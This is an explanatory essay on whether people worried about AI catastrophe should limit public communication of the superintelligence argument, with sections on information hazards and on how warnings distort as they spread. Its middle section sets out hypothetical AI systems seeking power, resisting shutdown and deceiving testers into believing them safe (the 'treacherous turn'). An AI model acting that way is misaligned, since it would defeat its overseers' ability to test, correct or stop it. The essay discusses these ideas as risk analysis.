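# Should the public communication of complex ideas about AI risk be deliberately limited?

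## What is being limited, and how the question arose

The debate over limiting public communication about AI risk is about how much people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI should tell everyone else about their reasons. It takes place mostly among people who already believe the danger is serious, most of whom belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, campaigners and funders who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. According to *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of ‘Doing Good’* (2023), 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of world problems since 2016. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its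 future. Some people who see such a risk coming have told as many others as they can. Others have kept to small, well-prepared audiences or given the public a reduced version, and their critics say that this makes dangerous development harder to slow.

The fear concerns superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Its best-known proponents are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises their views, Bostrom holds that the possible outcomes are so extreme, good or bad, that research on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend) must come before the system itself. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.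 Neither view requires a malicious machine. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, explains that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would still have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. "Slowing AI development" means holding back frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Proposals range from testing and licensing rules that would add months or years to a project to an indefinite worldwide halt in the training of more powerful systems. Governments could target the large, expensive data centres where developers train frontier AI, which are difficult to hide, although Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that smaller and decentralised systems could weaken this form of control.

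### What counts as a deliberate limit

A limit is deliberate when the people who hold an idea choose to restrict who hears it, when, through which channel or in how much detail. People who limit what they say about AI risk often do several of these at once, but each has different reasons and drawbacks.

A limit on audience means explaining the danger to AI researchers, company staff or officials but not to the general public. Transformer's 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a long-standing "inside game" of roughly this kind, in which people worried about alignment took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks and argued for caution from there. It quotes a report by the research group Social Change Lab that called most such advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Such careers are not always a deliberate limit,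 because a person can join a government office to be where decisions are made without having any view about what the public should hear.

With a limit on channel, anyone may listen, but the speaker keeps to long texts, lectures and conversation and avoids the mass media. The usual reason is fidelity, meaning how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives when one person passes it to another. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* concludes that a concern for fidelity favours meetings in person, local groups and nuanced research pieces over newspapers and television. In practice this also restricts the audience, because most people will never read a long book.

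Others accept that the public should hear the argument, but would wait until they have something definite to ask for or enough allies ready to act on it. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post, faults PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, for acting prematurely and in ways that could do far more harm than good. The post does not object to publicity itself, since it also criticises another campaign for talking mainly to Twitter users in jargon that shuts out everyone else. In 2026, after a violent attack that PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

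A limit on content gives the public either a reduced message or a different one. PauseAI US is a mild example of reduction. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for all sorts of reasons, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Someone can therefore join because they worry about jobs or privacy, without accepting, or even knowing, the argument about superintelligence. A campaigner who is deeply worried about extinction but talks to voters about fraud and unemployment instead is giving them a different message.

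That last case comes close to deception, though deliberately saying less than one believes is not the same as lying, which is asserting what one believes to be false. If the campaigner also cares about unemployment, everything she says may be sincere. But if she lets her listeners suppose that unemployment is her chief worry, she has misled them with true statements, and they may feel cheated when they find out. Limits on audience, channel and timing carry less of this danger, because they leave people uninformed without giving them a false impression of the speaker's motives.

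Ideas can also be lost or narrowed as they spread without anyone choosing to limit them, which is called passive filtering. Brundage recorded an early example. After Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed Bostrom's concerns, many opinion pieces tried to debunk them by pointing to the limits of the AI of the day. Bostrom had argued that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but that the safety problem was large enough to justify starting research at once. The pieces missed this argument, so their readers were left with an easily dismissed claim about imminent robots.

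Specialist language can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the AI safety community's influence. The same jargon presumably keeps newcomers out, even if no one adopted it for that purpose. An outsider who has heard little about superintelligence cannot easily tell whether somebody decided not to tell him or the idea was lost or distorted as it spread. These two causes are connected, because people who have seen one idea distorted are the most likely to restrict how they spread the next.

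### Technical secrets and the argument itself

Much confusion in this debate comes from conflating technical detail that could help somebody build or misuse a dangerous system with the argument that AI is dangerous. A person might withhold either, but the controversy over public communication is about the argument. Both sides nevertheless use terms that fit technical detail better.

The central term is information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He distinguished several ways this can happen. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable reader can work out the details, as with the idea of using fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to an idea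 that is already available can also cause harm, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. His example is a public discussion of defences against viral attack, which may signal to an enemy that viral weapons are worth pursuing.

Most technical secrets in AI belong with the data and the bomb-like ideas. Kembery sorts them into methods for bypassing a system's safeguards and "capability keys", which draw unexpected abilities from a system without much extra computing power. The keys include the weights of a dangerously capable model, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained system. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company, published a policy on such information, with several levels of secrecy and an appointed coordinator to assign material to them. Kembery criticised the policy for not explaining concretely why a piece of information should fall into one level rather than another, and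 for not holding the coordinator to account for mistakes. Still, the basic case for some such secrecy is widely accepted, and a person can support it while publicising the argument about superintelligence as widely as possible.

The argument that a superintelligence might be uncontrollable does not explain how to build one. If spreading the argument is hazardous, the hazard must come largely from the attention it draws to AI's power. A minister or an investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity may remember only that AI could be very powerful. The way the argument is presented may matter too, since Bostrom observes that a vivid description can trigger reactions that dry prose would not. These are guesses about how audiences respond, and they need a kind of evidence that isn't needed to show that publishing a pathogen sequence is dangerous.

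Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a critic who thinks the argument about superintelligence is mistaken cannot object to it on that ground. Such a critic fears the spread of an error. Calling information hazardous also does not settle what to do about it, or by itself justify secrecy. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater ones, and that policies restricting information have historically served special interests. Where partial information causes the problem, he thought supplying more might be the remedy. He also mentioned choosing a suitable format and context, which is close to what advocates of limiting the channel have in mind and far from censorship.

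Caution that makes sense for technical details can spread to the discussion of AI risk itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this among the ways society could fail to deal with existential risk from AI, because researchers' joint work on safety suffers once they regard talking to each other about the subject as a possible information hazard. The same passage warns that opinions on AI risk could become tied to political ideologies, as opinions on climate change already correlate with party affiliation. Reticence carries more risk of hindering safety work, and mass campaigning probably carries more risk of politicisation, so neither is simply the prudent course.

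### From web forums to public campaigns

In the 2000s people discussed the danger in small online and academic circles, and LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded at the end of the decade, later became a primary hub for the subject, as *From paperclips to bombs* recounts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far beyond those circles, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports that it became a New York Times bestseller. Effective altruists nevertheless grew wary of the mass media during the 2010s. Vaughan (2017) put this caution into writing in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, and *Revisiting EA's media policy* suggests that it was unofficial policy well before then. In 2023 two open letters carried the warning into general news. One called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. The other,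 which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Parts of the AI safety community began to turn to public campaigning in the same year, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which changed its strategy to put policy and communications ahead of research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a mass-market book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2026 leaders and staff of the AI laboratories also issued public warnings.

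Early discussion of AI risk was limited partly for reasons other than a policy of silence. Bostrom described how serious academics may shun a topic that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, which can keep a subject small even if no one wishes to hide it. Brundage noted that before 2014 the literature on long-term AI risk consisted mostly of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. These were public, but few people outside the field would have come across them.

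What people were asking for also changed. In the mid-2010s, an open letter sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, described research on making AI robust and beneficial as important and timely. Musk gave $10 million for such research. A research programme like this needs scientists and donors, but not the voting public. Meanwhile, the AI safety community gained influence by other routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and found its members spread across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. While the aim was to solve alignment in time, keeping the discussion among specialists seemed to have few drawbacks. Demanding that governments slow or halt an industry is different, because elected politicians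 will want to know whether anyone outside the field cares.

### The positions and what divides them

People who take AI risk seriously now hold four main positions on how to communicate it. Some want the full argument made through long texts and conversation, because they expect mass media to distort it and the distorted versions to do lasting damage. Others worry more that warnings speed up the race to build AI, because people who understand how powerful it could be will resolve to have it first. A third group would tell everyone what they believe, including about the risk of extinction, because they doubt that governments will act without public pressure. A fourth would speak first about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or fraud, and build a coalition around worries that people already have.

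Several of the disagreements between them are about facts. If warnings speed up AI development, people who speak plainly are damaging their own cause. If nobody can keep the argument quiet, or if silence only means that the public hears the companies' account instead, then holding back achieves nothing. The case for speaking plainly depends on whether public concern slows development in practice or only shows up in opinion polls. Evidence can help answer all of these questions, but it helps much less with who has the right to decide what others hear about a danger to their own lives. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about that.

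## Why the argument about superintelligence is hard to shorten

Most people will only ever hear a short version of the argument about superintelligence, so it matters whether a short version can be accurate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the full argument into six premises, while *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Five steps are enough to show what the reasoning depends on.

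1. People can build AI systems much more capable than humans.
2. Capability does not bring good goals with it.
3. Most goals give a capable system a reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
4. Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goals that its makers intend.
5. If a very capable system has the wrong goals, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

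The case for expecting much more capable machines rests partly on physical comparisons. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse but a brain has to fit in a skull. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to outperform people. Brundage quotes a doubt the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised in 2015, that the growing complexity that limits human brains might also limit machines. Bengio has since become prominent for warning about the danger.

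Bostrom calls the claim about capability and goals the orthogonality thesis, and he makes it with some caveats. In Brundage's example, an agent as intelligent as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. The claim about resources and shutdown is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some sub-goals help with almost any final goal. The grass-counter can't count once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Specialists still argue about how far this reasoning holds. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results that bear on the thesis.

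Training is a problem because developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing in its goals line by line. The behaviour may look right for the wrong reasons. Carlsmith argues that it may be much harder to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive enough to deploy. A badly chosen goal causes trouble even if the system learns it perfectly. In an example Brundage repeats from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, people instruct an AI to keep them "safe and happy" and it entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

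Engineers normally learn from their failures, but with superintelligence they may not get the chance. Carlsmith compares AI with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. Bostrom worries that such a system would trick its testers into believing it safe, which he calls a treacherous turn. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the opposite, a "sordid stumble" in which a system gives itself away while it is still weak. Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, treats this as an open question on which one side must be wrong about any given system.

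### What people put in place of a missing step

A listener who misses a step in the argument may still try to explain the conclusion, and each missing step makes a particular mistake more likely. If the speaker never explains that a capable system need not have good goals, the obvious explanation for a disaster is that the machine has turned evil, a story familiar from science fiction. But a system seeking land or energy for some other purpose could harm people who were merely in its way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) opens by calling "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question.

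Without instrumental convergence, the listener knows that a machine might have odd goals but not why one whose goal is to count grass would ever resist anyone. The listener may assume that resistance requires a will to live, and so a conscious mind. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers cannot be conscious and therefore cannot be motivated to destroy humanity. The usual reply, which Baum reports, is that the danger depends on a computer's capacity to affect the world, not on its inner life. Baum leaves the question open and cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who doesn't consider it entirely settled either. Still, anyone who thinks the standard argument assumes conscious machines has misunderstood it.

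The most natural objection is that people could simply unplug the machine. The objection is reasonable if nobody has explained why a capable system would anticipate being unplugged and try to prevent it. Some people with training or experience in AI hold this view too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. (The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with that result.) The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned.

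Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. He may be right, but only about 10% of the people he contacted replied, and people could just as easily have read about AI safety because they were already concerned. Some of those who trust the off switch may also know the argument and reject it.

Published writing shows the effects of two other omissions. If listeners don't hear why future systems could be far more capable, they judge the warning by the AI they know, as happened in the opinion pieces about Bostrom's book. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further, writing that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum replied that a survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. And if the speaker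 leaves out the problem of training, it seems that programmers can solve the problem just by telling the machine to behave.

Mistakes like these are hard to undo. Baum describes experiments in which people heard a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still gave the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. A political argument is very different from a story about a fire, but a campaigner who plans to start with a crude version and correct it later still risks leaving people with the original mistakes.

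Speakers leave out steps even when they have plenty of time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning behind each, from long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The median argument had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Pessimistic conclusions needed slightly more premises than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 against 5.47, but that gap is too small to explain by itself why warnings are hard to get across. A more likely reason is that optimists can safely leave more unsaid, because listeners already know that machines have off switches and that people have lived through earlier technologies.

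### Conditions, confidence and objections

A short version of an argument can include the right steps and still give a false impression of how much the author claims. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, an estimate he called subjective and "highly-unstable", and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His figure covers only the years to 2070, and only scenarios in which all six of his premises hold. By catastrophe he means that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems, which need not mean that everybody dies. A newspaper might report that a philosopher sees a one-in-ten chance of AI killing everyone, which would leave out the date and the premises and overstate the outcome.

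Short versions of the argument often rely on a comparison instead of reasons. One popular comparison is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI. Someone who has heard only the comparison will have no answer to either point.

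Comparisons can also fail to make the danger feel real. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* criticises two of Yudkowsky's favourites, financial markets and the chess program Stockfish. Both convey what it is like to face something one can't outguess, but only within a narrow field. According to the post, asking people to imagine a Stockfish for every human activity is such a large step that they laugh. They can also dismiss a chess program as a tool, no more dangerous than a calculator.

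### Why more steps can make the danger look smaller

Spelling out every step has a cost of its own. Someone who thinks each of the five steps 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A listener who finds each of the argument's five steps quite plausible, at 80%, can still conclude that disaster is unlikely, because multiplying the probabilities gives about 33%. At 90% for each step the result is 59%, and at 50% it is only 3%. A speaker who gives the conclusion without the steps avoids this effect, but may leave the audience more certain than the argument warrants.

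The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. If people give each premise 80%, the two premises of Cappelen and colleagues yield 64%, and Carlsmith's six yield 26%. Yudkowsky considers this way of estimating risks hopeless. An Alignment Forum entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates his complaint with the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which came to about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets put his chances at 75%, whereas two more stages at 50% would have implied 25%. According to the entry, Silver probably failed to imagine how different the world would look once Trump had won the early rounds. People are also reluctant to give anything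 a probability as high as 95%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost any event look improbable.

Another reply is that the five steps describe only one route to disaster. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish five ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. States, other institutions, individuals or an AI system might intend the killing, or no one might. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which many smaller harms erode economic and political structures until a further event triggers an irreversible collapse. If two independent routes each had a 33% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of escaping both would be 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, so the chance of disaster would be about 55%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in only one route would therefore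 understate the total risk.

But the routes may not be independent. If all of them require AI to become extremely capable, and that is 80% likely, no number of routes can push the total above 80%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing routes can also mislead in the same way as listing steps. A 10% chance for each route seems modest, but ten independent routes would give a 65% chance of disaster, and an imaginative person can always raise the total by thinking of more.

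Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster happens only if all four safeguards fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the most optimistic of these figures and think the risk is at least 5%, but their calculation also shows how disagreements about each safeguard can compound into very different estimates of the overall risk. A headline that gives a single number leaves out both the safeguards and the disagreements about them.

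### Five words for thousands of people

The size of the audience also limits the message. The best-known statement of this idea in the AI safety community is Raemon's *You Get About Five Words*, a LessWrong post about how much detail people can share when they need to act together. At 100 words a minute, three hours a day, a person can say about 4.3 million words to one colleague in a year of workdays. Ten people might each read a few books, or 200,000 words. A hundred people will have several blog posts in common, and a thousand will have perhaps one. For thousands of people, the limit is about five words.

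Raemon begins by admitting that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", and asks readers to take them seriously but not literally. But his motivating example was real. Leaders in effective altruism had called the movement "talent constrained", meaning that it lacked people with certain highly specific skills. Many readers thought it needed talented people in general, applied for jobs and were frustrated when they didn't get them. The phrase had spread without the longer posts that explained its intended meaning.

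One reader objected that a religious group of about two million people recites a 245-word creed twice a day and reads through an 80,000-word text every year. Others pointed to Walmart, which coordinates 2.2 million people, to the pages of contracts behind every credit card, and to LessWrong itself, where two random active users have probably read much of the same material. Raemon replied that hierarchies, rituals and social pressure can all carry more detail, but that somebody has to build them first. He linked the number five to working memory, which he thought could hold three to seven familiar chunks at once. A reviewer objected that a chunk can be much larger than a word.

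No measurement supports the figures, and a crowd can demand a halt to AI development without sharing any argument for it. These criticisms don't refute the weaker claim that detail tends to disappear as an audience grows unless some institution preserves it. Experiments on how messages change as people pass them on can test that claim more directly. One commenter, Zvi, offered a list of takeaways that includes a five-word version of the argument about superintelligence: "Default AI destroys all value." This version keeps a hint of a condition in the word "default" but omits all the reasons.

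### The case that the core idea is simple

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, takes the opposite view in its guide *How to discuss AI Risks*, which says that "the core idea is simple" and needs no specialist terms. The guide's two-sentence version is that many experts believe people will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and that there is a good chance people won't be able to control what these AIs do. The guide recommends "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "alignment". It also advises speakers to start from what everyone already wants, such as medicines without unexpected side effects, and to be open about their own uncertainty.

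There are good reasons for this view. The two sentences don't mention evil or conscious machines, so they are unlikely to encourage those misunderstandings. The words "many experts" and "a good chance" keep some of the uncertainty that short versions are said to lose. Jargon doesn't make the argument more accurate for someone who can't follow it. People also regularly act on warnings they couldn't defend in a debate. A patient may give up smoking without knowing how smoke damages a cell, and her doctor hasn't misled her by leaving that out.

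Field's survey offers some support as well. About 77% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although most of them knew little about instrumental convergence. Evidently people can accept a mild version of the conclusion without knowing the specialist's argument for it. However, 43% of the same respondents thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

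Two sentences can state the danger but can't show that it is real, because they give "many experts believe" in place of the reasons. If a listener asks why people couldn't just switch the machines off, an adequate answer has to explain instrumental convergence, and probably deception in testing. If she doesn't ask, her response will depend on how far she trusts the experts, who disagree enormously. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero.

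Other complex sciences can be summarised briefly and accurately. Burning coal and oil adds gases to the atmosphere that trap heat. Vaccines prepare the immune system to recognise an infection. Few people could defend either statement against a determined critic, but they don't have to, because researchers have settled the main points and a doubter can look up the evidence. Baum similarly notes that the evidence clearly shows childhood vaccines do not cause autism, whereas many claims about superintelligence concern a technology that doesn't exist yet and that relatively few people have studied.

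A warning can come before the science is settled. When a weather service announces a 30% chance of a dangerous storm, its warning is short, accurate and useful, even though hardly anyone understands its models. People believe it because they have been able to check thousands of earlier forecasts. No one has a comparable record of predictions about superintelligence, so an honest short warning has to mention both the danger and the disagreement among experts. The Center for AI Safety's two sentences come close to doing this, if the listener remembers both.

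## How ideas change as they spread, and whom they reach

Psychologists have long studied how the details of a message change as people pass it on. Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments in *Remembering* (1932). In his method of serial reproduction, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person read only that version and did the same, and so on. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale. British volunteers replaced its strange details with familiar ones. Schwartz reports in *Remembering Bartlett* that they recalled the canoes as rowing boats, and a dying man with something black coming out of his mouth as foaming at the mouth. A listener may similarly replace a machine whose goal is to count grass with an evil robot.

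Textbooks often cite Bartlett's experiments as showing that memory always distorts. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his results don't support so strong a claim. He chose an exotic story because he expected it to change, and his volunteers wrote alone, which he admitted was very different from telling a story to listeners. In an earlier book he had observed that stories told within a single group often keep their theme and almost their exact wording. On Ost and Costall's reading of his theory, people retain material that fits what they already know and alter material that doesn't. If so, the argument about superintelligence should survive well among regular readers of LessWrong, who already know its parts, and change most when it spreads beyond them.

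Much of the loss seems to happen when one person passes the message to another. An experiment in *Bartlett revisited* compared people who recalled the same word list several times with people who passed a list along a chain. Recall held steady when the same person repeated the list but fell markedly along the chain. Arguments are very different from word lists, but the result suggests that someone could remember what she learned from a long book, and much of it could still be lost when she tells a friend.

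### A warning passed along a chain

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the same method to study how people pass on information about the risks of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers ran 15 chains and recorded every conversation. They identified 61 separate pieces of information in the transcripts, followed each one down the chains, and marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan.

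Most of the information was soon lost as people passed it on. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Losses were heaviest at the start, and after that each remaining piece had about a one-in-five chance of being lost at every step. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what one chain contained at the first position was missing from another, rising to 87% by the tenth. One group ended up talking about Greenpeace protests and another about breastfeeding.

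The negative statements lasted longer than the positive ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that by the tenth position about 24% of the negative statements remained, but only 11% of the positive ones. What people heard also changed how worried they were, roughly according to this rule:

new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old concern)

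Concern runs from 0 to 1, and the negative share is the proportion of negative statements among those that took a side. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.53. When she passes the message on, she is likely to tilt it towards her new opinion, though this effect was weak, with a correlation of 0.25 between people's concern and how they altered the message.

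The participants were fairly worried to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that retelling makes every risk sound worse. Because none of them knew much about triclosan, the researchers measured their attitude to chemicals in food and cosmetics, which averaged about 0.65. In computer simulations based on the results, a balanced message became alarming among worried people and reassuring among unworried ones, and after enough retellings the original message hardly mattered. By the same logic, a warning about superintelligence might grow more frightening among people who already distrust technology companies, while among enthusiastic investors it might become good news about how powerful AI will be. Both groups would lose most of the reasons behind the warning.

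A message can also alarm people who are not anxious. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) gave 146 people articles about triclosan and asked them to tell somebody else about it. The articles raised less concern among the people the researchers had first put under stress than among the others.

### Whether bad news travels further

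Several other experiments suggest that bad news spreads more easily than good news. A review of storytelling in science, *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, describes a study in which people recalled more from stories about negative events than from stories about positive ones, and turned ambiguous events into bad ones when they passed the stories on. Participants in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* were somewhat readier to believe statements about hazards than statements about benefits (average scores of 4.74 and 4.34). *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* proposes that people may judge someone who warns of a danger to be more competent, which would give everyone a social motive to pass warnings on.

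Yet false reassurances spread faster than true warnings in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*. Players could tell their neighbours in a network that they were in danger or that they were safe, and they sent safe signals more readily. A related experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, let groups play several rounds. When a disaster was on its way, false reassurances spread further in the first round, but true warnings spread further in the later ones. Perhaps the players had to go through a round before they took warnings seriously, which is discouraging if people face the real danger only once.

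The two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem, because people can retell a frightening story without acting on it, whereas the players had to decide whether to evacuate. Warnings about AI can be stories to retell or calls to act. People may enjoy repeating that machines could take over the world and still ignore a request to support a halt in development.

*From Storytelling to Facebook* points out that people in a chain experiment have to remember a story and retell it, while people online need only decide whether to share it. A shared essay arrives word for word, but people are probably more likely to share one vivid sentence from it than the whole text.

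### Opinion leaders and editors

Some people pass on much more than others. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet found this when they interviewed about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, several times during the 1940 presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that conversation seemed to matter more than radio and newspapers, which they had expected to sway voters directly. They also reported that certain people, whom they called opinion leaders, followed the media closely and then talked about politics with everyone else. Ideas therefore often travel from the media to opinion leaders and then to less interested people, a pattern known as the two-step flow.

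Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld examined these leaders more closely in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. The women who influenced others on fashion were mostly not the ones who influenced them on public affairs, and leaders usually resembled the people they advised. Deutschmann and Danielson later limited the model in *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (1960), which found that most people learned of big events directly from the media. Conversation probably affects how people interpret the news more than whether they hear it.

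If this holds for AI, a person's opinion leader is more likely to be a cousin who works in software than Bostrom or Yudkowsky. An advocate who explains the full argument only to specialists still reaches the public through people like the cousin, but can't control what those people say.

Editors choose which stories reach the public before readers can pass them on. For *The "Gate Keeper"* (1950), David Manning White persuaded an editor at a small American newspaper to keep every agency story he rejected in one week and write down why. The editor used about a tenth of the agency material. He often cited lack of space, but many of his other explanations rested on his own tastes and opinions. Social media now let people publish without an editor, but campaigners still need an editor's approval to get on the evening news.

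Roger Kasperson and colleagues combined these influences in 1988 in a framework called the social amplification of risk. As *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences’ risk perception* summarises it, scientists, news media, opinion leaders and ordinary people all act as "amplification stations", which can make a risk seem larger or smaller, first when they pass on information and again when they respond to it. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* mentions insurance costs and a loss of trust in institutions as possible consequences of the response. The framework suggests where to look for changes in how people perceive a risk, but it doesn't predict whether a particular risk will seem larger or smaller. Moussaïd and colleagues noted that researchers had widely assumed the framework but seldom tested it.

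In a recent experiment, *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, media coverage that stressed the risks of asking generative AI for health advice made people see it as riskier. Coverage had a larger effect than either of the other factors tested, whether the system was a specialist medical one and whether it did better than people expected. But bad health advice is easy to imagine, and coverage of superintelligence may not have the same effect.

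### Frames, and how AI professionals use them

A frame, a term sociologists owe largely to Erving Goffman, is a simple scheme people use to interpret a complex matter. People tend to adopt frames that fit their interests and experience (this fit is called resonance), and rival groups compete to have their own frames accepted. For example, recycling firms in the postwar decades fought the phrase "resource recovery", which covered both recycling and burning rubbish. They got it changed to "resource recovery and recycling", and their industry expanded rapidly. A new technology has few settled frames, so people borrow them from familiar things, such as films or earlier machines.

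Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the frames people use for AI. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A computer program placed each word at a point in a mathematical space where words with similar uses lie close together. It then found clusters of words, or topics, which the researchers named. In the Twitter posts, the five words closest to the topic they called "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest words to a newspaper topic on campaigns about such risks included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The five Twitter words describe what might happen but not why a machine would do it, though five words are a very small sample of any discussion.

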